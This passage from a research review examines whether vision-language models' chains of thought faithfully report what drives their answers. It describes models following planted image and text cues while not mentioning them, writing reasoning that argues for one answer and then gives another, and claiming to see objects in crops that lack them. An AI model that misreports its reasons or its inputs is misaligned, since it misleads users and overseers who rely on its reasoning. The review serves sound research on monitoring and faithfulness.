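The rates cover only questions that the model answered correctly with the helpful cue and incorrectly with the misleading one. Its answers to these questions followed the cue both times, so only "relied" counts as faithful.

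Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, reported relying on cues much more often than the others and had smaller accuracy gaps. The other models, including two that had learned to reason from written examples, almost never reported relying on a cue, however strongly it affected them. Even the models trained by reinforcement learning reported image cues less often than text cues, and hardly ever cited the thickness of a box or the position of an object.

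Models may admit using text cues more often than image cues partly because the text cues are more obvious. An explicit hint is easier to notice and cite than a slightly thicker line. In a companion test, text-only models rarely admitted relying on the order of the options, so subtle text cues often go unreported too. Obviousness may not be the whole explanation, since the models also admitted using a hint more often when it was in the question than when it was written on the image.

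The comparison of training methods is limited too, because the four models trained by reinforcement learning (QVQ, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5) differ from the rest in more than their training. The researchers also couldn't read all the chains directly. OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, and the researchers had to prompt Gemini to write its reasoning in its answer.

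Later studies of misleading text also complicate the result. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) gave models mathematics problems whose full text appeared in the image, along with hints towards wrong answers. Models trained to reason mentioned the hints more often, but their long, fluent chains of thought could still appear to follow the image when the answer came from the hint. The other models' shorter chains mentioned the hints less often but contained more visible conflicts with the image. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that misleading captions substantially reduced the robustness of models trained by reinforcement learning. Such training may therefore make a model more likely to mention a cue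 without making its whole chain trustworthy.

#### Cues that nobody planted

Planted cues are artificial, so Balasubramanian and colleagues also used two collections of photos that already contain misleading patterns. In Waterbirds, the model has to classify a bird as a water bird or a land bird against a background that may not match. In CelebA, it has to decide whether a celebrity has blond hair. Blond hair is more common among the women in the collection, so blond men and non-blond women break the pattern. "Admitted" is the share of chains that include the background or the person's gender as a reason.

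| Model | Waterbirds accuracy: match → conflict | Admitted | CelebA accuracy: match → conflict | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 95% → 36% | 94% | 94% → 87% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% → 64% | 76% | 91% → 88% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 96% → 85% | 87% | 93% → 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 90% | 70% | 92% → 87% | 0% |

LLaVA-CoT, one of the models trained on written examples, almost never cited a planted cue, but it cited the background in 94% of its Waterbirds reasoning chains, so it was able to cite some cues. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models cite cues that seem reasonable to use. For example, a lake is some evidence for a water bird, but a person's gender is a poor reason to call their hair blond. The researchers say they have no theory to explain the difference.

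The 0% for CelebA is hard to interpret because there are no paired photos that differ only in gender. The accuracy gaps are small, so gender probably changed few answers, and many chains that mention only the hair may be accurate. Similarly, a chain may cite the lake even when the model would have given the same answer without it. These collections show which cues models cite, but not whether a particular chain is faithful.

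### Chains that argue for one answer and give another

Many unfaithful chains argue smoothly for the wrong answer, but Balasubramanian and colleagues also found "inconsistent" chains, which reason correctly towards one answer and then give the other. In one example, the model had to say whether a pillow or a desk was closer. It reasoned that the desk could not be the closer object, noted that it had been told to follow the hint, and chose the desk. That chain at least mentions the hint, while others switch answers with no explanation.

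Inconsistent chains were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, which makes sense because the cue then conflicts with the model's own reasoning. The pattern held even when the researchers included questions on which the cue had not changed the answer. They suggest using inconsistency as a warning sign, since a reader can spot it without knowing the cue.

Treating inconsistent chains as a warning would miss many of the cases where a warning is most needed, because they appeared less often with image cues, which models also seldom mention. If a thicker box leads a model to write that the desk looks closer and then answer "the desk", the chain is consistent. The warning could also raise false alarms, because GPT-4.1 was told to count a mismatch between the answer and its option letter as an inconsistency, and a model can reason well and then type the wrong letter.

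### Admitting a cue and resisting it

Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested whether models that mention misleading cues are also better at resisting them. They used pictures of coloured polygons, recoloured COCO photos, and questions about artistic style and visual similarity. They added marks to the image, a suggestion to the text or, in some tests, both. They counted any explicit reference to a cue as an acknowledgment, even if the model rejected the cue. This is broader than "relied", which requires the reasoning chain to give the cue as a reason.

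They use two main measures:

targeted-error rate = answers that choose the wrong option the cue endorses / all answers

silent-failure rate = targeted errors whose reasoning acknowledges no cue / all answers.

When there are two cues, an error does not count as silent if the model acknowledges either one. The main comparison uses the same 50 polygon scenes as the earlier Qwen2.5-VL-7B example, in which marks on the image indicated a wrong colour. In a second condition, a text suggestion indicated the same colour.

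| Response | Image cue only | Image and text cues |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue and acknowledges one | 4 | 43 |
| Follows the cue in silence | 40 | 6 |
| Resists and acknowledges a cue | 3 | 0 |
| Resists in silence | 3 | 1 |
| **Targeted-error rate** | **44/50 = 88%** | **49/50 = 98%** |
| **Silent-failure rate** | **40/50 = 80%** | **6/50 = 12%** |

Someone who looked only at silent failures would conclude that adding the text had greatly improved the model. In fact, it made five more errors. The two rates can move in opposite directions because

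silent-failure rate = targeted-error rate × (1 − share of targeted errors acknowledged).

The share acknowledged rose from 4 of 44 to 43 of 49, which more than offset the extra errors. A written suggestion can increase both acknowledgment and errors, because it is easy to repeat and adds pressure towards the wrong answer.

Although acknowledgment rose, it was usually incomplete. Of the 49 targeted errors with both cues, 35 came with reasoning that mentioned only the text. Just eight came with reasoning that mentioned the marks in the image, although the marks alone had produced 44 errors. A benchmark that gave credit for naming either cue would hide most of these omissions.

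Qwen3.5-9B is an even clearer example of a model that acknowledges cues and still follows them. With both cues present, it acknowledged at least one in all 48 of its eligible polygon scenes but followed them in 24, up from eight with the image cue alone. Gemma3-4B was the only one of the four models tested on polygons to have more silent failures after the text was added. On the recoloured photos, silent failures and targeted errors both increased in all four models.

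#### Asking for more disclosure

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also prompted models to describe their evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes, this prompt reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent failures from six to zero, but the model still made 39 targeted errors. On 65 recoloured photos, its targeted-error rate rose from 83% to 95%. Across 12 combinations of model and task, the prompt increased targeted errors in seven and reduced them in three.

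Warning the model that the cue might be wrong did not reduce its errors either. When the text attributed the suggestion to an earlier annotator who might be mistaken, the model mentioned the suggestion far more often but followed it just as much. On 49 scenes, silent failures fell from 39 to 5, while targeted errors stayed at 43.

#### How far the results go

The rise from 44 to 49 errors is small. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 18 percentage points, and widening the interval to account for the study's other comparisons makes it include zero. The fall in silent failures is much larger than its margin of error. The researchers chose this comparison as their main one after the fact, and adding the text changed both how strong the cues were and how easy they were to mention. They present the result as a counterexample to the idea that fewer silent failures mean more resistance to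 the cues, not as a general law.

The 50 scenes also exclude the half of the 100 polygon scenes that the model got wrong without any cues. The open models have only 4 to 9 billion parameters. An AI judge labelled the acknowledgments, though it agreed with the final human labels on 112 of 113 judgments in a sample.

Newer closed models also followed cues in small tests that included both an image cue and a text cue. GPT-6 Luna chose the wrong answer the cues pointed to on 19 of 22 questions about style and similarity, and never mentioned a cue. It did not follow the cues on any of 48 recoloured photos. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and acknowledged a cue every time. These samples are too small and varied to rank the models, but they show that a single acknowledgment rate for a model would mean little unless the task were also specified.

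### Changing the evidence in the image

Counterfactual tests change something that might matter to the answer, such as an object in the photo, rather than planting a cue that should not. They then compare the model's answers and explanations before and after the change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, by Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), does this by removing visual evidence. Süss's thesis, *Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations for Vision Language Models* (2026), extends two tests from text to images and automates the removal of objects.

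The tests assume that an explanation should mention whatever the answer depended on. Suppose a model accepts the statement "Someone cycled here" about the bench photo and explains that the bench is beside a path. If removing the bicycle makes the model reject the statement, the bicycle mattered and the explanation left it out. The visual counterfactual test (vCT) applies this reasoning to objects. The visual correlational counterfactual test (vCCT) builds on a text-only test that measures whether explanations mention a factor more often when it has a larger effect on the model's probabilities. The vCCT can also use changes that weaken an answer without reversing it.

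Süss tested seven models on SNLI-VE, a dataset in which a model judges whether an image supports a statement. The models' explanations were often faithful, but every thorough check found some that weren't. Explanations were more faithful when the model answered before explaining. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a faithful chain of reasoning must cause the answer, because an explanation written after the answer can't have caused it.

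*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) presents EDCT, a method that finds the visual evidence a model cites in its explanation, edits that part of the image and asks the question again. In one example, a model identified a racket partly by its strings. After the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited strings.

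Editing the image does not always change the answer. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it can still recognise the car without headlights, but its new explanation must not mention them. A judge model therefore gives each response one point if the answer fits the edited image and another if the explanation does. The two are multiplied to give the score for the edit, so a response passes only if both fit.

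On 300 image-question pairs, the average score ranged from 0.44 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. After the first edit, Gemma's answers fitted the new image 62% of the time and its explanations only 46%. Questions about spatial relations were the hardest for all six models. The automatic scores matched 83 of the 88 verdicts on which two human annotators agreed, but switching the judge from Qwen3-235B to GPT-5.2 lowered Gemini's score from 0.60 to 0.54.

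A model may get a low EDCT score either because it cited the strings without using them or because it failed to detect that they were gone. In the second case, its explanation misreports the image but may accurately report what the model detected in the image. The test also can't certify a good explanation, since Ding and colleagues say a pass means only that they detected no inconsistency under the edits they tried. Their scores don't consistently track the measures of Balasubramanian and colleagues, so a model's result on one test is a poor substitute for its result on the other.

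### Three definitions of causal faithfulness

The tests give conflicting results partly because researchers mean different things by a faithful chain of reasoning. In the earlier empty-seat case, for example, the model writes "There is no one on the seat" but answers "Nobody" only when the user remarks that the seat is probably empty.

| A chain is faithful if … | Test | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|
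| it admits the factors that changed the answer | Look for the user's remark in the chain | Unfaithful |
| it lets a reader predict answers to altered questions | Predict the answer without the remark | Unfaithful |
| its text causes the answer | Replace the sentence with "A man is on the seat" | Faithful, if the answer changes to "A man" |

#### Admitting the cue

The main objection to the admission test is that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They tested three small language models on text questions with planted hints. The admission test labelled at least 80% of the relevant chains unfaithful in every setting. However, where they could, they also checked the chains labelled unfaithful by making the model unlearn a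 reasoning step. For Llama-3.2-3B, this changed the answer in at least half of the chains they could check, which means the step had mattered.

They also sampled many chains for each question and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* chains admits the hint:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over questions,

where *n* is the number of sampled chains that follow the hint, *c* is the number of those that admit it, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 chains. They take the increase with *k* as evidence that the chains were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

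That inference is weak. If each chain has a one-in-eight chance of disclosing the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − (7/8)¹⁶, or about 88%. Any hint that a model occasionally discloses will produce a similar increase, but a user normally reads only one chain. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or in marks beside the options, which the researchers themselves interpret as genuine unfaithfulness.

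Their broader point still limits what the admission test can show. In the 2026 version of their paper, they claim that missing hint words are not enough to prove a chain unfaithful, though they do not claim that all chains are faithful. A chain can reasonably omit minor influences, but a cue that reverses the answer is not minor, and a reader deciding whether to trust the answer would want to know about it.

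#### Predicting other answers

By one definition, an explanation is faithful if it lets a reader predict the model's answers in related cases. If a model says a seat is free because nobody is on it, the reader should be able to predict its answer when someone sits down. This definition is practical because people read explanations partly to learn what a model will do next. Researchers can also apply it without planting cues in the input. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked text models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately. Some models answered "yes" to both or "no" to both, and justified each answer. The rate reached 13% in one production model, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

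Balasubramanian and colleagues object that this definition assumes a model is logically consistent. A model could hold contradictory beliefs and accurately report the one it used each time. The wording of a question can also cause vision-language models to make mistakes, as Zhang found when reversing questions about which shape was in front. A wrong prediction may therefore show only that a model is inconsistent or sensitive to wording, not that it misreported its reasons.

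#### Causing the answer

Researchers can test whether a chain of reasoning causes a model's answer by editing the chain, replacing it with filler or cutting it short. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues cut chains short in 18 vision-language models and found that in many of them the final answer was fixed before the reasoning began or within its first few steps, so the reasoning that followed can't have produced it. On mathematics problems, later steps improved the accuracy of models trained to reason but made little difference to the others.

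A model's written reasoning can influence its answer without explaining it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 recoloured photos with misleading cues and supplied the beginning of its response. The model got 30 right when given the reasoning it had written without the cues, 38 when given only the answer from that reasoning, and one when given the reasoning with the answer removed. The supplied text had a large effect, but it seems mostly because it suggested an answer.

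Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) likewise found in text models that a chain of thought can steer an answer without faithfully reflecting the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava showed that a planted hint can influence an answer through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint. In the empty-seat example, the remark may lead the model to write "There is no one on the seat", which may then lead it to answer "Nobody". That sentence would be a cause of the answer, but a reader wouldn't learn about the remark from it.

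Admission is the most useful of the three definitions for a user who wants to know whether something improper affected an answer, but it covers only cues that someone thought to test.

### Can a model report a cue it did not notice?

A chain of thought may not mention a thicker box because the model did not detect the difference in thickness. The model may also have detected the difference but not represented it as a reason for its answer, or represented it as a reason and left it out of the chain. Planted-cue tests count all three cases as unfaithful, although only the last could be concealment.

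Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not ask their models to identify the marks, so they can't tell which of these happened. A simple follow-up could show the model the image in a new conversation and ask what marks it contains. A model that couldn't find them then probably couldn't have named them in its reasoning. If the model did find them, the result would be harder to interpret, because the question directs it to look for marks.

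They looked for traces of the cues inside three models by copying each model's internal state from just before its final answer into a text-only prompt without the reasoning. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability of the endorsed wrong option was 38.5 percentage points higher when the state came from an image with marks than from the same image without them. It rose whether or not the reasoning had mentioned the marks. The state therefore carried the cue's effect on the answer, but that does not show that the model represented the marks as the source of that effect.

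A model can recognise a cue and still misreport its influence. Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Heart Means Recursion* that, on simple coding problems, adding a picture of a red heart could steer models towards recursive solutions, in which a program calls itself. The models could offer an interpretation of a symbol when asked, but their interpretations and reasoning differed substantially from its effect on their behaviour. To report the heart's effect correctly, a model would need some information about how it would have answered without it.

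The same problem arises if a thicker box makes an object look closer to the model. "The desk looks closer" may then be an accurate report of what the model perceived, and all it could report. The chain is still unfaithful under the admission definition because it leaves out the box that changed the answer, but it is not a lie. Training models to disclose cues can't fix this kind of omission unless they also learn to detect the cue and its effect. A user who suspects that a mark influenced an answer can learn more by removing the mark and asking again than by asking the model to explain its answer.

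## Reasoning with crops and other intermediate images

Removing something and asking again can also test whether a model relies on the images it requests while it reasons. Suppose the empty bench takes up a small corner of a large photo of a park, and a model enlarges that corner, writes "The seat is empty" and answers "Nobody". The model might give the same answer if it received a patch of trees instead, so the enlarged image doesn't prove that it checked the bench.

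### How a model zooms in

A distant bench in a photo may get only a few visual tokens. To get a closer view, some models write a tool call, a short command that includes the coordinates of a rectangle. A program cuts this rectangle out of the original photo, enlarges it and adds the crop to the conversation as a new image. The model then has visual tokens for both the crop and the full photo, and can answer or request another crop.

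Researchers call reasoning with crops and other intermediate images "thinking with images". Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, credit OpenAI's o3 with popularising it. Open models that use it include DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Mini-o3, all based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Most of the research concerns cropping, though other tools can sharpen an image or draw marks on it. In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.3% when it could only crop and 53.0% when it was given a set of these extra tools.

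A crop is more convincing than a sentence such as "Let me check the image again" because a reader can see which part of the photo the model requested. But the crop only shows what entered the model's input. It may miss the relevant object, and even a good crop may have no effect on the answer.

### Changing the text or the crop

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* reports an experiment that alters either the text or the crops in a model's reasoning and leaves the other alone. To alter the text, GPT-4o inserts a mistake that supports a wrong option, so "The seat is empty" might become "A man is on the seat". To alter a crop, a program moves and resizes the rectangle until it barely overlaps the original. The two measures are

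textual effect = accuracy with altered text − accuracy with nothing altered

visual effect = accuracy with altered crops − accuracy with nothing altered.

The researchers tested DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner on V\* Bench, which has 191 questions about small objects in large photos, and on HR-Bench, which has images with resolutions of 4K and 8K. The effects are in percentage points:

| Model | Benchmark | Textual effect | Visual effect |
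|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V\* Bench | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel Reasoner | V\* Bench | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Pixel Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| Pixel Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | −3.16 | −0.55 |

All six textual effects were statistically significant, but none of the visual effects were. Replacing the crops with random noise had similarly small effects on average. These are net changes, in which answers that became wrong can cancel out answers that became right, so the researchers also counted changes in both directions. Altering the text still changed more answers than altering the crops.

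However, the altered text is a stronger intervention than the misplaced crop, because it supports a wrong answer while the crop only lacks evidence for the right one. A crop edited to show a man on the bench would be a closer match. Keeping the text fixed can also preserve what the original crop showed. If the reasoning still includes "The seat is empty", the model hardly needs the crop. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, rejected a similar design for this reason.

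### Relevance and sufficiency

In the same experiment, GPT-4o also scored the crops. A model's crops are relevant if they support every claim in its answer. They are sufficient if GPT-4o can answer the question correctly from the crops alone. A clear crop of the empty seat should pass both tests, and a crop of trees should fail both.

On V\* Bench, DeepEyes's crops were relevant to its answer in 50.0% of cases and sufficient in 59.4%. For Pixel Reasoner, the figures were 26.2% and 41.0%. Yet DeepEyes answered 89% of the questions correctly and Pixel Reasoner 87%, so many correct answers followed crops that could not support them. This is partly because DeepEyes's crops were tiny, averaging 0.7% of the photo. On questions about the relative position of two objects, which usually require both to be visible, only about 10% of its crops were relevant.

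GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on about 90% of these judgments. It was stricter than the annotators about Pixel Reasoner, whose crops they considered relevant in 37.2% of cases.

*CodeV* (2025), which introduced a model of the same name, uses a simpler score, the share of correct answers for which at least one crop clearly shows the object the question is about. Like relevance and sufficiency, this score measures whether a model requested a useful region, but it can't show whether the model then used that region.

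### How much the returned image adds

Wang and colleagues describe tool use with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what can affect what. It contains three routes to an answer:

- photo and question → answer
- tool call → returned crop → answer
- tool call → answer

The last route is a shortcut, in which requesting a crop changes the answer regardless of what the crop shows. For example, writing "I'll zoom in on the empty seat" could make a model more confident that the seat is empty.

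To separate the effect of the crop from this shortcut, Wang and colleagues measure how strongly a model favours the correct option at a given point in its reasoning:

*g* = *p*(correct option) − *p*(most likely wrong option).

They measure *g* after the real crop and again after an unrelated crop of the same shape from the same photo, keeping all the earlier text and the tool call the same. The difference is the visual evidence gain:

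visual evidence gain = *g* after the real crop − *g* after the unrelated crop.

Suppose *g* is 0.2 before the model zooms in on the bench, 0.9 after it receives the bench and 0.7 after it receives trees. The real crop was followed by a rise of 0.7, but only 0.2 of that came from what the crop showed. These are the averages for three models on V\* Bench:

| Model | Rise in *g* after real crop | Rise in *g* after unrelated crop | Visual evidence gain |
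|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

The content of the crop accounted for about 13% of DeepEyes's average rise, a little over half of Mini-o3's and nearly all of Qwen3-VL-8B's.

Qwen3-VL-8B's average combines very different cases. In 64% of its calls, *g* was already above 0.95, and the crop added almost nothing. In the other calls, the average gain was 0.55. When the model's final answer was wrong, the average gain was −0.20, so the real crops tended to push it away from the correct option.

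#### Where the accuracy gains come from

The researchers also compared each model's accuracy with and without the tool, then attributed the gap to different kinds of attempt. They classed an attempt as "calling without looking" if *g* was above 0.95 before the first call or no crop had a visual evidence gain of at least 0.01. An attempt was "calibrated" if at least one crop helped and the model stopped requesting crops once *g* passed 0.95, without reaching the limit of 12 calls.

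| Model | Calling without looking | Calibrated | Accuracy gain from the tool | Part from calibrated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 72.8% | 7.9% | 0.0 points | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 58.6% | 24.1% | +4.4 points | +3.5 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.7% | 20.9% | +6.9 points | +7.6 points |
| Mini-o3 | 34.6% | 45.0% | +5.5 points | +3.3 points |

(The calibrated part can exceed the total because other attempts lost accuracy.)

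Most of the gains came from calibrated attempts, partly because an attempt is calibrated, by definition, only if a crop moved the model towards the correct answer. The other label, "calling without looking", is too broad. It includes attempts in which a crop pushed the model towards a wrong answer, although the crop did affect the model, and attempts in which a model that already favoured the right answer may have used the crop to double-check.

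### Swapping the bench for trees

Suppose a model requests a crop of the bench, but the program returns a patch of trees. If the model still answers "Nobody", that answer did not depend on seeing the bench in the crop. The unchanged answer does not show whether the model noticed the trees, or whether it used the full photo. What it writes next can help:

| Response to the trees | Interpretation |
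|---|---|
| "The crop shows an empty seat. Nobody." | The model misreports the crop. Its answer could come from the full photo or the language prior. |
| "The crop shows only trees, but the seat looks empty in the full photo. Nobody." | The model describes the crop correctly and cites another source for its answer. |
| "That missed the bench. I'll zoom in again." | The model appears to notice the problem, and a later crop may decide the answer. |

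Changing the full photo as well would help show whether the first answer came from the photo or the prior.

Zhao and colleagues ran this kind of swap on V\* Bench and checked whether each model's next response said that the object was in the crop:

| Model | Denied an object that was there | Reported an object that was not there |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% |
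| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% |

DeepEyes reported the object in nearly every crop, whether or not it was there. CodeV was rewarded during training for cropping the right region, but it usually reported that the object was absent even when the crop contained it. A score that only checks whether a crop contains the object would miss this failure.

DeepEyes may behave this way partly because its answer is often settled before it receives the crop. It had stated or implied an answer by then for 88.0% of the questions, and 95.2% of those answers matched its final one. Pixel Reasoner did this for only 21.8% of questions, so its false reports probably have another cause.

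### Ignored or merely redundant?

A crop repeats part of a photo that the model still has. If the full photo shows the bench clearly enough, a model that uses images well could answer "Nobody" with or without the crop. An unchanged answer would then show that the crop was redundant, but the model may still have examined it.

On V\* Bench, Chen and colleagues tested nine models, including several leading ones from early 2026, and replaced every crop with a black image. The models still answered 76–87% of the questions correctly, compared with 32–46% when they had only the text. The full photo was evidently enough for many questions, so V\* Bench is a poor test of whether a model can use crops.

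For *VisualNeedle*, the researchers wrote 300 questions about details that are hard to make out without zooming in. The relevant region almost always covers less than 1% of the image. They also varied what the tool returned to two of the models:

| Tool output | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No tool available | 16.3% | 14.3% |
| Requested crop | 56.0% | 31.2% |
| Black image | 12.0% | 8.3% |
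| Blurred crop | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Random crop | 25.7% | 23.7% |
| Random crop without the target | 13.3% | 10.3% |

Both models clearly used the crops when a question required them, so a model's insensitivity to crops on easy questions may not carry over to harder ones.

Redundancy does not explain all of the earlier results, though. DeepEyes scored 9.0% on *VisualNeedle* without the tool and 7.7% with it, even though zooming should have helped there. Redundancy also doesn't explain false descriptions of crops, such as reporting a bench in a patch of trees, even if the model had already correctly identified the bench as empty.

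A model can find the right region and still answer incorrectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both got a crop containing the target in about 77% of attempts, but GPT-5.4 answered far fewer questions correctly. Some of its crops may have been too large to make the target legible, and it may have misread others.

### Are swapped crops too unusual?

During training, the tool normally returns the region the model requested. If the model requests a bench and receives trees, the tool has malfunctioned, so the model's reaction may reveal little about how it uses ordinary crops.

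Some results from Wang and colleagues support this objection. When they replaced every crop with a random one, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on V\* Bench fell from 91.1% to 30.4%, largely because it kept requesting new crops until it reached the limit without answering. Forcing it to answer raised its accuracy to 73.0%, still below the 84.2% it scored with no tool at all, so the random crops must have done harm beyond withholding useful evidence. The fall from 91.1% therefore overstates how much the real crops helped. With black images instead, which are easier to recognise as a fault, accuracy fell only to 61.8%. In one case the model wrote an apology for a technical issue and answered from the original photo.

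The objection applies less to results that don't involve swapping. Zhao and colleagues had people examine crops that the models chose. When these crops missed the object, DeepEyes still reported the object as visible 87% of the time and Pixel Reasoner 91%. The relevance and sufficiency scores also come from the models' own crops.

### Testing the explanations through training

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model would request crops and then ignore them. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* attributes the problem to training that rewards a model for including crops, whether or not they are useful. Its researchers instead rewarded small crops that were sufficient to answer the question. On V\* Bench, the resulting model's crops were sufficient in 75.9% of cases, well above the rates for DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. The crops' measured influence on the answers increased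 much less. The visual effect was −3.66 points, which is statistically significant but small, and the average effects on HR-Bench were not significant. Without the requirement for small crops, the model learned to request roughly the whole photo twice.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training questions, many of which a model can answer without zooming. When they repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on V\* Bench, while the share of crops in which it reported an object that wasn't there rose from 51.7% to 100%. They then trained a new model, FaithTwI, on questions that it answered better when given the right crop, and added a reward for answering directly when it didn't need a crop. FaithTwI correctly recognised whether the object was present in 94.5% of swapped crops.

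This result only weakly supports their explanation. With both the question selection and the added reward removed, the figure was still 91.9%. A short initial training phase mattered far more. It used 1,000 worked examples, some of which showed how to recover when a crop misses its target. Without this phase, the model reported seeing objects in 96.3% of the crops that lacked them, even though its later training still favoured questions for which the right crop was useful.

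Wang and colleagues' related hypothesis is that rewards based only on the final answer can't distinguish a useful crop from one that contributes nothing to the answer. FaithTwI's rewards did not check its crops either, so a model can still learn to read crops accurately under such rewards if it starts from suitable examples.
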